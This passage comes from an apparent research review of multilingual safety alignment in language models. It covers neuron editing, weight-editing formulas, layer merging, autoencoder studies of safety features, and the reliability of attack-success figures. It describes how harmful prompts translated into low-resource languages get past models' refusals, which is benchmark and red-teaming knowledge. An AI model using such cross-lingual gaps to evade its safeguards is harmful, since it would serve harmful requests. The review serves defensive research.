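Selected neurons did better every time, but their advantage ranged from slight to nearly the whole effect. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that the degree to which languages share safety features varies by model and peaks in the middle layers.

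The last two rows compare training data in the same model. With multilingual data, training random neurons worked almost as well as training selected ones, but with English data alone it worked much less well. One plausible reason is that a model can learn to refuse directly from examples in the test language, almost regardless of which neurons are trained. Without such examples, it may matter more whether the trained neurons are shared with other languages. The two studies also differed in other ways, including how they chose the neurons and how long they trained, so the comparison is only suggestive.

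The comparison with LoRA is less clear. On MultiJail, Llama-3.1-8B's rate after LoRA was 33.1% in the first study and 5.9% in the second. The first study also lists identical LoRA results for Gemma and Llama, to two decimal places, on both of its benchmarks, probably because one model's results were copied to the other by mistake.

In *Safety Kernel* (October 2026), Xie, Shen and colleagues tested a stricter idea of sharing by letting LoRA change only feed-forward outputs shared by six languages, but found that LoRA without any restriction made models safest. For each language, they selected the 5,000 outputs that best distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, then kept only those on all six lists. This left 0.12% to 0.15% of the outputs they examined.

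| Outputs that LoRA could change | Qwen3-8B: attack success (%) | Qwen3-8B: MGSM (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: MGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.4 | 56.0 | 26.5 | 47.0 |
| All | 5.5 | 44.4 | 4.7 | 38.1 |
| Selected in English, same number as shared | 8.3 | 45.0 | 6.8 | 43.9 |
| Selected in any of the six languages | 6.4 | 58.5 | 4.9 | 46.2 |
| Selected in all six languages | 7.5 | 58.0 | 5.3 | 46.1 |

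Restricting the training made it slightly less effective for safety but preserved the models' mathematical ability. Training only the outputs shared by all six languages worked better than training an equal number selected in English. Training every output selected in any language worked slightly better still, on both safety and mathematics. Selecting outputs related to safety therefore seems to matter more than requiring every language to share them. The training comparison didn't include a randomly selected set of outputs as a control, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from training fewer outputs.

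Xie and colleagues also tested five languages that they did not use to select the outputs, including Vietnamese, Javanese and Russian. Average attack success fell from 18.7% to 4.8% in Llama and from 14.4% to 9.0% in Qwen. Miao and colleagues set a stricter condition in their test, using languages that were absent from the training data.

### Different prompts select different neurons

A separate group, Li, Su and colleagues (2026), found in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that the lists of safety neurons depend heavily on the prompts used to make them. They applied an earlier neuron-selection method to each of ten sets of harmful prompts, mostly in English, then divided the number of neurons on all ten lists by the number on at least one. The result, which would be 1 if the lists were identical, was between 0.48 and 0.62 in the four models they tested.

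Removing neurons that were also important for harmless prompts lowered the overlap to between 0.14 and 0.19. Zhang et al. and Miao et al. use the same kind of subtraction to isolate safety neurons. Requiring all ten lists to agree is strict, but the result suggests that these methods don't identify one fixed set of safety neurons, even in English.

This doesn't contradict the training results, because several different sets of neurons could be useful for teaching refusal. But it makes the number of neurons shared between languages harder to interpret, because lists for two languages may differ due to the prompts, the languages or both. Using translations of the same prompts reduces this problem, though translation errors can still affect the lists. A useful check would be to make two English lists from different prompts and compare their overlap with the overlap between English and Swahili.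 Training the neurons in each English list separately would show whether the differences matter for safety.

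## Editing weights by formula instead of training

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) calculate a change to a model's weights directly, instead of training selected neurons on example refusals in many small steps. Their method, Sparse Weight Editing, measures how harmful English prompts activate the model's safety neurons, then solves for a weight change that makes harmful prompts in other languages activate those neurons similarly. It needs prompts translated into each language but no example answers, and the edited model runs without extra components.

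### How many safety neurons languages share

Liang and colleagues look for safety neurons in the feed-forward layers by comparing each neuron's activity on harmful and harmless prompts. A neuron qualifies if its average activity rises on harmful prompts by over two standard deviations more than is typical for its layer, or by more than one standard deviation of its own activity. For example, a neuron that averages 0.9 on harmful prompts and 0.3 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5, meets the second criterion because its activity rises by 1.2 standard deviations.

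These neurons respond to harm, but they don't necessarily cause refusal. To test whether they do, the researchers multiplied the activity of the English safety neurons while the model ran. Harmful answers became less common in several languages, though by widely varying amounts.

To find the reason, the researchers measured how much the lists of safety neurons for different languages overlap. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was higher among high-resource languages than among low-resource languages or between the two groups. Amplifying English safety neurons may therefore have little effect in a language that relies on different ones.

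Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, also found limited sharing. They switched neurons off to find those that mattered for every harmful prompt in a set. The overlap between English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese was typically below 30%. They divided the number of shared neurons by the number in one language's list, which gives higher figures than Jaccard similarity. For example, two lists of 100 neurons with 30 in common overlap by 30% on their measure, but have a Jaccard similarity of 30/170, or about 18%.

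The conclusion that safety does not transfer between languages goes too far, because removing the English refusal direction weakened refusal in every language that Wang and colleagues tested. A strict cutoff can also put a neuron on one language's list but not the other's when its effect in the two languages differs only slightly.

Sparse Weight Editing changes the weights that feed the chosen neurons so that a harmful Bengali prompt produces activity closer to what its English version produces. The method doesn't rely on existing overlap.

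### What the formula minimises

At a given layer, let X hold the inputs from harmful prompts in other languages, with one row per prompt. W holds the weights that feed the safety neurons, with one column per neuron, and Y holds the target activity from English. The gap to close is

D = Y − XW

If S holds the inputs from harmless prompts, the method looks for the weight change Δ that minimises

‖XΔ − D‖² + γ‖SΔ‖² + λ‖Δ‖², with rank(Δ) ≤ r

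Each squared term is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. ‖XΔ − D‖² measures how much of the gap remains after the edit. ‖SΔ‖² measures how much the edit disturbs harmless prompts, and γ sets how much that disturbance counts. ‖Δ‖² discourages large weight changes, and λ sets how strongly.

The edit has rank at most r, so it can respond to at most r independent patterns in the input. This should stop it from fitting accidental features of a small set of prompts.

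The formula leaves out the function that turns a neuron's input into its activity, so even a solution that closed the gap completely would only approximate the English activity.

### Solving for the weight change

The solution takes five steps:

1. Combine the harmful inputs, the harmless inputs and the penalty on large changes into one matrix, Q = XᵀX + γSᵀS + λI, where I is the identity matrix.
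2. Calculate M = Q⁻¹XᵀD, which is the best weight change without a limit on rank.
3. Factor Q into RᵀR, where R is triangular, and calculate RM.
4. Apply a singular value decomposition to RM and keep only the r largest singular values.
5. Multiply the result by R⁻¹ to get Δ.

Steps 3 to 5 are necessary because an error in Δ that affects many prompts raises the objective more than one that affects few. For any Δ, the objective exceeds its unrestricted minimum by exactly ‖R(Δ − M)‖², so multiplying by R puts all errors on the same scale. The decomposition then gives the closest matrix of rank r.

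Rank had little effect on how often Llama-3.2-1B gave unsafe answers. Across the eight ranks tested, from 4 to 512, the rate varied between 14.9% and 17.5% with no clear trend. It was highest at rank 32, whose scores match those in the main results.

### An example with one neuron

With a single input and a single neuron, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Let x be the input from a harmful prompt, s the input from a harmless one and d the gap. The objective is then (xΔ − d)² + γ(sΔ)² + λΔ², and setting its derivative to zero gives

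Δ = x·d / (x² + γs² + λ)

The table shows the result for x = 2 and d = 3, with λ close to zero.

| Harmless input s | γ | Weight change Δ | Shift for harmful prompt | Shift for harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the harmless prompt gives the neuron no input, the edit closes the whole gap of 3 without moving the harmless prompt. If both prompts give the same input, the edit closes only half the gap and moves the harmless prompt just as far. Raising γ to 3 moves the harmless prompt less, but only because it weakens the edit for both prompts.

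With more dimensions, the edit can act on parts of the input that only harmful prompts have. Suppose the harmful input is (2, 1) and the harmless one is (2, 0). A weight change of (0, 3) closes the gap completely and leaves the output for the harmless prompt unchanged. The more the inputs from harmful and harmless prompts overlap, the harder it is to find such an edit.

### A penalty on disturbing harmless prompts

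The term with γ, which Liang and colleagues call a null-space constraint, penalises changes that affect the harmless inputs but does not rule them out. The edit can therefore still shift harmless behaviour when that closes more of the gap. A true null-space constraint would allow only changes with no effect on those inputs, so that SΔ = 0.

In the two-dimensional example, when large weight changes are also penalized and γ and λ are both set to 1, the formula moves the harmful prompt by about 1.9 and the harmless one by about 0.9. A true null-space constraint would move the harmful prompt by 1.5 and the harmless one not at all.

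*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) edits facts in language models. It starts from an older formula that penalises changes to other knowledge, much as Sparse Weight Editing penalises changes on harmless prompts, and replaces the penalty with a projection that removes any part of the edit that would affect protected inputs.

A projection doesn't guarantee full protection either. With enough varied inputs to protect, usually no weight change keeps the outputs for all of them exactly the same. Developers therefore ignore directions in which the protected inputs barely vary. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) found that this lets through small disturbances that accumulate over thousands of edits. This accumulation matters less when developers make a single safety edit.

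*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the projection to refusal. It calculates a matrix that maps the hidden states of harmful prompts to a refusal direction and those of harmless prompts to nearly zero, then adds the result while the model runs. Combining this projection with translated prompts would show whether stricter protection makes Sparse Weight Editing much less effective.

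Both approaches protect only inputs that resemble the harmless examples. Liang and colleagues took their harmless examples from NaturalReasoning, a set of reasoning questions, so their edit may still affect harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### Why the formula needs prompts in other languages

If languages shared their representations completely, an edit calculated from English alone would work in every language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, tested this by using AlphaEdit to edit facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English. The edited model ranked the new answer above the old one in 76% of cases in English, 59% in German and 37% in Hindi.

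The share of an English edit that reached the same fact in another language peaked at about 40% in German but stayed below 8% in Hindi and Urdu at every layer. Sparse Weight Editing avoids part of this problem by including inputs from the other languages in the calculation.

It also means that the method has not been shown to work in languages left out of the calculation. Liang and colleagues translated the prompts for the edit into all eight test languages, so only the test prompts were new in the evaluation they describe as zero-shot. Tencent's Hunyuan-MT-7B translated both sets of prompts, so the results may not hold as well for prompts that native speakers write.

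### Results in eight languages

The test set contains 313 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, an English benchmark, and their translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew. Qwen3Guard, a moderation model, classified the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that were unsafe, calculated from the paper's counts for all eight languages because some of its averages for MPO leave out two.

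| Model | Original | Edit | MPO | MPO and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.3 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 60.9 | 47.7 | 30.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 21.4 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.7 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

The edit made every model safer on average. Compared with MPO, which trains on safe and harmful answers, the edit worked better in both Llama models and worse in all five Qwen models. Using both methods was safest on average in every model, although in Qwen2.5-1.5B the edit added almost nothing to MPO. The paper does not specify which languages its MPO training covered, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods would perform with the same data.

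The averages hide large differences between languages. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edit reduced unsafe answers in Bengali from 110 to 65 but raised them in Hebrew from 39 to 46, an increase small enough to be chance. Unsafe answers in Hebrew also rose slightly in the smaller Llama model, from 109 to 115, but fell in all the Qwen models.

In Liang and colleagues' counts, summed over the seven models, unsafe answers fell by 24% in Bengali and 26% in Hebrew, but by 46% to 57% in each of the other six languages. The Bengali result doesn't support their claim that the gains are particularly pronounced in low-resource languages. MPO cut unsafe answers by nearly half in both Bengali and Hebrew. The edit may have helped less in these two languages because harmful and harmless prompts overlap more in them, which would limit its effect as in the worked example.

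English answers also became safer, which is surprising because the edit uses English as its target. In Qwen2.5-3B, unsafe answers in English fell from 61 to 14. The edit may be pushing the safety neurons beyond their usual activity on English prompts, much as the earlier amplification test did. If so, some of the improvement comes from making the model more cautious in general, which could also increase over-refusal. Liang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

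The absolute rates of unsafe answers also depend on which model judges them. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) used two judges on the same Bengali answers from Qwen3-8B. Gemma 3 labelled 32% of them unsafe, and Qwen3Guard labelled 17% unsafe.

### The cost to mathematics and general knowledge

Liang and colleagues tested general ability with MGSM, the multilingual mathematics test, and a multilingual version of MMLU. Average scores, in per cent, were:

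| Model | MGSM: original | MGSM: edit | MGSM: MPO and edit | MMLU: original | MMLU: edit | MMLU: MPO and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.6 | 18.4 | 19.5 | 26.5 | 27.2 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 37.1 | 37.0 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 7.8 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 32.7 | 31.0 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 21.0 | 20.3 | 18.2 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5 | 25.1 | 22.3 | 41.6 | 41.9 | 40.7 |
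| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.0 | 30.9 | 36.0 | 47.2 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0 | 31.6 | 38.7 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 47.7 |

Most scores changed by less than a point after the edit alone, with three exceptions. Qwen2-0.5B lost about a third of its already low mathematics score, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 2.4 points in mathematics, and Qwen2.5-3B lost 2.3 points in general knowledge. The smallest Llama model's MMLU score is uninformative because it was near guessing level before the edit.

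A further test on Llama-3.2-1B shows how badly the calculation can go wrong. Liang and colleagues left out each of two components, which they call "UtilityAnchor" and "Regular":

| Components used | Unsafe answers (%) | MGSM (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.3 | 18.6 | 26.5 |
| Both | 17.5 | 18.4 | 27.2 |
| UtilityAnchor only | 68.6 | 0.1 | 24.2 |
| Regular only | 17.3 | 11.0 | 26.0 |

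With UtilityAnchor alone, the model could do almost no mathematics and gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as before the edit. With Regular alone, it lost about 40% of its mathematics score but was as safe as with both components. The paper's own figures contradict its claim that using Regular alone weakens the safety gains. UtilityAnchor therefore seems to protect ability without adding any safety.

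The paper describes both components as anchor data but doesn't define them. The results would make sense if "Regular" referred to regularisation, the penalty on large weight changes. Without that penalty, the equation has no unique solution when there are fewer prompts than input dimensions, and solving it may produce enormous weight changes. Leaving out the harmless prompts would do less damage, but nothing would then specifically protect the model's mathematical ability. Whatever the labels mean, developers would need to check a model's general ability after every edit, because the calculation doesn't show whether the edit has damaged the model.

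### Combining layers from two models

Shin and Hwang also avoid further safety training in each language, but they combine existing models instead of solving for a weight change. They start with one version of a model fine-tuned on English safety data and another fine-tuned on ordinary instructions in the target language. For each layer, they compare how much the two versions changed during fine-tuning. They take the layer from the version where it changed relatively more, or average the two layers if the difference is small.

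Combining the two versions needs no training, though producing them does. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raised the average rate of unsafe answers in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu from 46% to 54%, as judged by Gemma 3. Combining layers lowered the rate to 31%. The version with only English safety training was safer, at 24%, so the combination is mainly useful to developers who want to keep what the model learned in the target language.

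The result of combining layers also depends on how well the English safety training transfers to other languages. In Qwen3-8B, the rate of unsafe answers in Swahili was 73% in the original model, 76% after that training, and 74% after the researchers combined the layers.

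## Tests of how far safety features are shared

Methods that tie refusal to shared representations assume that a harmful request activates much the same safety features in any language. Three studies from August and September 2026 examine that assumption. They look at how strong the English refusal signal is in four African languages, which layers contain safety features shared across languages, and why a safety score can change when a prompt is translated.

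### The English signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* introduces LoDNA, a dataset based on an English collection of questions that models should decline. The researchers translated the questions with Google Translate, and co-authors who were native speakers corrected the results to produce literal prompts. The same co-authors then rewrote each prompt as people in their own community might phrase it. Some changes were small. In a Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, only the word for "fake" changes, from "bandia" to "feki".

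To measure the refusal signal, the researchers took the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts at layer 16, once in English (r_en) and once in the other language (r_other), and calculated

retained signal = 100 × (r_en · r_other) / (r_en · r_en)

The result is 100% if harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. It is zero if the two differences are at right angles, and negative if harmful prompts lie on the wrong side of harmless ones. For literal prompts, the retained signal in per cent was:

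| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%, and half are negative. The localised prompts gave values within about three points of these, so cultural wording doesn't seem to be the main problem. This is a weak test, though, because the prompts were only lightly rewritten.

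The signal is low mainly because the non-English differences point in a different direction from the English ones. The published figures imply that they were also shorter, at 28% to 60% of the English length, but the shorter length alone would have left 28% to 60% of the signal.

### What the LoDNA measure can show

Some of the change in direction may come from the harmless prompts, whose source varied by language. The English prompts came from a collection of safety prompts, the Twi prompts from a corpus of translated sentences, and those in the other three languages from general instruction data. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language therefore reflects the type of text as well as harm.

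In an invented example, the first coordinate stands for harm and the second for type of text. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts is (4, 3) in English and (4, −5) in Twi. The harm coordinate is the same in both languages, but the retained signal is only (16 − 15) / 25 = 4%.

A well-covered language would have been a useful control. The researchers write that no suitable control language exists for models of this size, but Llama-3.1-8B refused most harmful prompts in German and Thai in Wang and colleagues' tests. If German also retained less than 10% of the signal when its harmless prompts came from a separate dataset, the problem would be the measure itself.

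Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, used better-matched prompts and got a very different result from the LoDNA study. They paired each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one and translated both into five Indian languages. In the middle of Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, the harm directions in English and the other languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. The choice of harmless prompts may explain only part of the difference, because the two studies also used different languages and models.

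The LoDNA measure is also correlational, as its authors acknowledge. It shows where hidden states lie, but not how changing them would affect the model's behavior. In Ivanova's experiment, the Bashkir refusal direction was almost at right angles to the English one, yet adding the English direction still halved compliance in Bashkir. Aziz and colleagues likewise found that harm often remained detectable in languages where models seldom refused.

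LASA provides the strongest evidence against reading the LoDNA result too broadly. LoDNA found no retained signal for Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili, yet a harm classifier that Yang and colleagues trained without Swahili data helped make the same model much safer in that language. The classifier uses layer 19 instead of layer 16 and can combine many directions, so it may pick up shared information that a single direction misses. The LoDNA result is therefore evidence against relying on one English direction at one layer, but it doesn't rule out sharing elsewhere in the model.

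The study's behavioural test has similar limits. On average, the models gave about a 1% probability to any of the standard refusals on a list. There is no English figure for comparison, and the test misses refusals that are worded differently. The probability was highest in Hausa, at 3.6%, although almost none of the English signal remained there. In Swahili it was only 0.2%, even though Llama's signal was much stronger in that language.

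### Safety features and language features

Faruna found a feature for steering with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set. These directions are the features, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a language.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* used sparse autoencoders at every layer of three models to test whether safety features are separate from features that mark the language. The researchers translated about 7,700 questions about risky uses of technology from English into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Three judge models labelled the answers. For each language and layer, the researchers selected the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a safe one, and the five that best identified the language.

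They measured entanglement by comparing the directions of two sets of features, A and B:

E(A, B) = average over i in A of [ max over j in B of cos(w_i, w_j) ]

Here w_i is the direction that feature i adds to the hidden state. The formula averages the five safety features' similarities to their closest language features. If those similarities are 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, entanglement is 0.30. Random directions in a model of Llama's size would score about 0.02.

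The same formula can compare the harm features of two languages to measure how far they share them. The results differed by model:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 28 | 42 |
| Layers where harm features predict best | 26–31 (English: 19) | 21–26 | 28–40 |
| Entanglement of harm and language, last third | 0.30 | 0.34 | About 0.1 |
| Where languages share most | Middle third | Last third | Middle third |
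| Highest similarity of harm features between two languages, last third | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Highest similarity between English and another language, last third | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

In Llama and Gemma, languages share safety features most in the middle layers, but those features predict the answer best in later layers. In Qwen, sharing and prediction both peak in late layers, and Arabic, Indonesian, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese form a group with especially similar features.

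English shared the least with other languages in all three models. This is surprising, because removing the English refusal direction weakened refusal in every language that Wang and colleagues tested. How the features were selected may explain some of the discrepancy. The harm features are those that predict harmful answers, which are rarer in English, so the English selection probably rests on fewer examples. Five features per language may also miss much of what the refusal direction captures.

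Some of the differences between models could come from the autoencoders. Qwen's had about 115,000 features per layer, compared with 33,000 for Llama and 16,000 for Gemma. Gemma's were also trained on the base model, before it learned to follow instructions. The study included no African languages, so it can't show how far Swahili or Yoruba shares safety features with English.

### Why sharing and safety peak at different depths

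A likely reason is that the features predict the model's answer rather than whether the request is harmful. Late layers turn shared meaning into the words of one language, so the features that best predict a refusal may appear only after the model has started preparing its answer in that language.

Kompella and Mahajan found a similar sequence in Sarvam-30B. Each layer of this model sends a token to a few of its 128 experts, small networks that work in parallel. At layer 11 of 19, five to seven of the ten experts most strongly associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. By the last layer, at most two were. The change in the hidden state that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction.

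Adding the harm direction at layer 10 each time Sarvam-30B produced a token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. In a comparison of layers, strengthening this shared signal in the same way worked better at the earlier layer, producing refusals for 93% of harmful prompts at layer 8 and 29% at layer 14. Sarvam-30B reasons mostly in English before it answers, so its languages may share more of their internal representations than languages do in other models.

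### Consequences for methods that choose a layer

These results suggest that no fixed depth suits every model. The halfway point would be reasonable for Llama but too early for Qwen.

The layers that LASA uses fit this pattern. Yang and colleagues chose layer 14 in Llama, in the middle third, and layer 19 in Qwen2.5-7B, at the start of the last third. Their selection rule is based only on meaning and language, yet in both models it picks the part where languages share safety features most. Two models are not much evidence, but the match supports finding the best layer separately for each model.

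The consistency loss makes translations similar at the final layer. In Qwen, where harm and language are strongly entangled near the output, this could also remove information about the language. Gemma should be less vulnerable. Bu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since Qwen lost some multilingual knowledge and Gemma didn't. The loss of language information could also explain their models' tendency to refuse in English.

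### Consequences for editing a few neurons

If a safety feature also carries information about the language, changing it can affect both. *When Safety Speaks a Language* tested this by removing five harm features while the models answered Hindi prompts:

| Model | Entanglement at the layer changed | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) | Fully fluent answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
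| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 27.2 | 8.2 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 50.9 | 19.6 | 79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.04 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 95 |

Llama and Qwen became much safer, but they also wrote less fluently and used Hindi less. Gemma stayed fluent and kept using Hindi, but its safety improved less. Because the judges counted incoherent answers as safe, incoherence may account for some of the improvement in Llama and Qwen.

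A test within Qwen gives better evidence that entanglement causes the damage. The researchers removed harmless features for Vietnamese and replaced its harm features with Chinese ones. The share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points, while harmful answers fell from 19.6% to 15.6%. When the researchers repeated the test with safety features nearly at right angles to the language features, the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by only about one point, and harmful answers fell from 19.6% to 17.2%. Choosing features that carry less information about language therefore avoided most of the damage but reduced the safety gain.

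The same risk may apply to methods that edit neurons. According to the study, Liang and colleagues' method, Sparse Weight Editing, can leave language intact only where entanglement is low. Multiple-choice tests can miss this damage, so developers would also need to check the language and fluency of longer answers.

Counting shared neurons can also be misleading. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the sets of safety and language features for Hindi shared few members (Jaccard similarity 0.09), but their directions had a similarity of 0.57. Different features can therefore have nearly the same effect. If the same is true of neurons, the low overlap that Liang and colleagues found between languages may understate how much those languages share.

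### Three causes of the same failure

Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, ask why a safety score changes when a prompt is translated. Their "semantic fiber" is a set of texts with the same meaning, such as a prompt and its translations. A "reader" is a direction that turns a hidden state into a score, and the model refuses if the score is above a threshold. They distinguish three causes:

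- **A poor reader.** The hidden state contains enough information to recognise harm in both languages, but the reader also responds to language. A different reader would fix the problem.
- **A mixed representation.** A change of language has the same effect on the hidden state as a change in harm. No reader can respond to harm and ignore language, so the representation itself has to change.
- **A poorly conditioned case.** A suitable reader exists, but it relies on such a small difference that slight errors overwhelm it.

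In an invented example, a harmful English prompt has the hidden state (1, 0) and a harmless one has (0, 0). The original reader uses only the first coordinate, and the model refuses above 0.5. Translation into Swahili lowers that coordinate by 1.2, so the harmful prompt scores −0.2 and the model answers it. What happens to the second coordinate determines whether a new reader can help:

| Cause | Harmful Swahili prompt | Score that ignores language | Effect of an error of 0.05 in the second coordinate |
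|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reader | (−0.2, 1.6) | First + 0.75 × second | 0.04 |
| Mixed representation | (−0.2, 0) | None | – |
| Poorly conditioned | (−0.2, 0.06) | First + 20 × second | 1.00 |

With a poor reader, the new score is −0.2 + 0.75 × 1.6 = 1, the same as in English. The score is also 1 in the poorly conditioned case, but an error of 0.05 changes it by as much as the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. In the mixed case, the second coordinate can't be used to correct the score.

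The original score is the same in all three cases, so measuring how far it falls in translation can't identify the cause. Ahnouch and Elaachak instead use the angle θ between the harm direction and the space of language changes. For a harm direction of length 1, the shortest reader that ignores language has length

‖r‖ = 1 / sin θ

This is 1.25 for the poor reader in the example and about 20 in the poorly conditioned case. In the mixed case θ is zero, so no such reader exists.

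By this formula, even strong entanglement may be repairable. A similarity of 0.57 with a single language direction would require a reader of length only 1.2. Several language directions together can require a much longer reader, so the average similarity between features isn't enough to determine which cause applies.

The mixed case, which is the kind of failure that Aziz and colleagues describe, might also be fixed with a separate threshold for Swahili. This remedy falls outside this framework, which looks for one score that works in every language. In the example, the harmless Swahili prompt scores −1.2 and the harmful one −0.2, so a threshold of −0.7 would distinguish them. A separate threshold would work less well if translation shifted some prompts much more than others.

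Ahnouch and Elaachak tested the theory on artificial data for three cases with the same original scores. New readers reduced the difference between translations by 71% in the poor-reader case, 13% in the poorly conditioned case and not at all in the mixed case. They built the data to have these properties, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show which cause is common in language models.

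Their only test on a real model used a small multilingual sentence encoder, which turns sentences into vectors but doesn't generate answers. They scored 300 professionally translated sentences by similarity to an English query. A readout designed to completely ignore language increased the differences between translations by 47% on new sentences. A less strict version reduced them by 7% in the languages used to build it and by 13% in three others.

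The paper classifies this encoder as poorly conditioned and calls the query a safety direction, but both the query and the sentences were harmless. The test shows that developers can apply the method to a real model, but it provides no direct evidence about refusal.

### Whether training can create sharing

Developers of methods that retrain or edit a model can reply that languages don't have to share safety features beforehand. The LoDNA and autoencoder studies examined models before any of these methods had changed them. Liang and colleagues found low overlap, concluded from it that the representations needed "active reorientation" towards English, and designed their weight edit to provide it.

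The consistency loss gives the best support for this reply. In tests by Bu and colleagues, training with it gave translations of new prompts highly similar internal representations and made Qwen much safer in Swahili, where English DPO alone had barely helped. Liu and Niehues also made translations' representations more similar in the middle layers and saw modest gains on a task unrelated to safety.

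More similar representations don't always improve behaviour. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that training encoders to match translations often made sentence representations more similar without consistently improving accuracy on other tasks. Matching individual tokens frequently reduced accuracy. Encoders don't generate refusals, but the result shows why high similarity alone doesn't prove that safety training transfers between languages.

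Making a model share safety features across languages may require data in each language. Miao and colleagues conclude that safety learned from high-resource languages doesn't carry over reliably without training data in the target language. The consistency loss needs translated prompts, and Sparse Weight Editing needs the hidden states those prompts produce. This approach is therefore weaker for languages that developers leave out, and it doesn't help steering or classifiers that use a model's existing hidden states.

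Researchers could test the reply by applying the consistency loss without any Hausa or Twi prompts, then comparing the model in those languages before and after training. They would need closely matched harmful and harmless prompts to check whether the harm directions in Hausa and Twi moved closer to the English one, and whether refusals rose more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. If both happened, training would have created sharing that extends beyond the languages it covered.

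## How transfer is measured, and how far the numbers can be trusted

Three research groups tested Qwen2.5-7B on Swahili prompts from the MultiJail benchmark, before and after training it with MPO, a method that copies the English margin between safe and harmful answers. They reported attack success rates of 98%, 56% and 31% before MPO, and 92%, 46% and 0.3% after. The differences between groups are larger than many of the improvements reported in papers on multilingual safety. Most of the disagreement seems to come from how each group counted answers that were neither harmful nor refusals.

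### Where the harmful prompts come from

Most of the methods use translations of English prompts:

| Test set | Harmful prompts | Languages besides English | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 315 | 9 | Native speakers |
| AdvBench-x | About 520 | 6 in the MPO study | Manual, according to the MPO study |
| HarmBench, as used for LASA | About 100 | 9 | Machine, apparently GPT-4o |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, as used for the consistency loss | 180 | 9 | GPT-4o |

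MultiJail's prompts come from an English collection of people's attempts to provoke a model into harmful answers, and they cover 18 kinds of risk. Its nine other languages are Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Swahili is the only African language among them, so a good average on MultiJail is not evidence that a model refuses harmful requests in Yoruba, Hausa or Amharic.

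Miao and colleagues also report MultiJail results for Hungarian, Afrikaans, Nepali and Japanese, which the original set doesn't include, so they must have used additional translations. Their best example of transfer to a language left out of training, Nepali, therefore depends on translations from outside the benchmark.

AdvBench-x consists of blunt instructions to do something harmful, which models refuse more readily than the prompts in MultiJail. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, untrained Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.5% of the English prompts in AdvBench-x and 14.6% of those in MultiJail. A method can therefore look much safer on one set than on the other.

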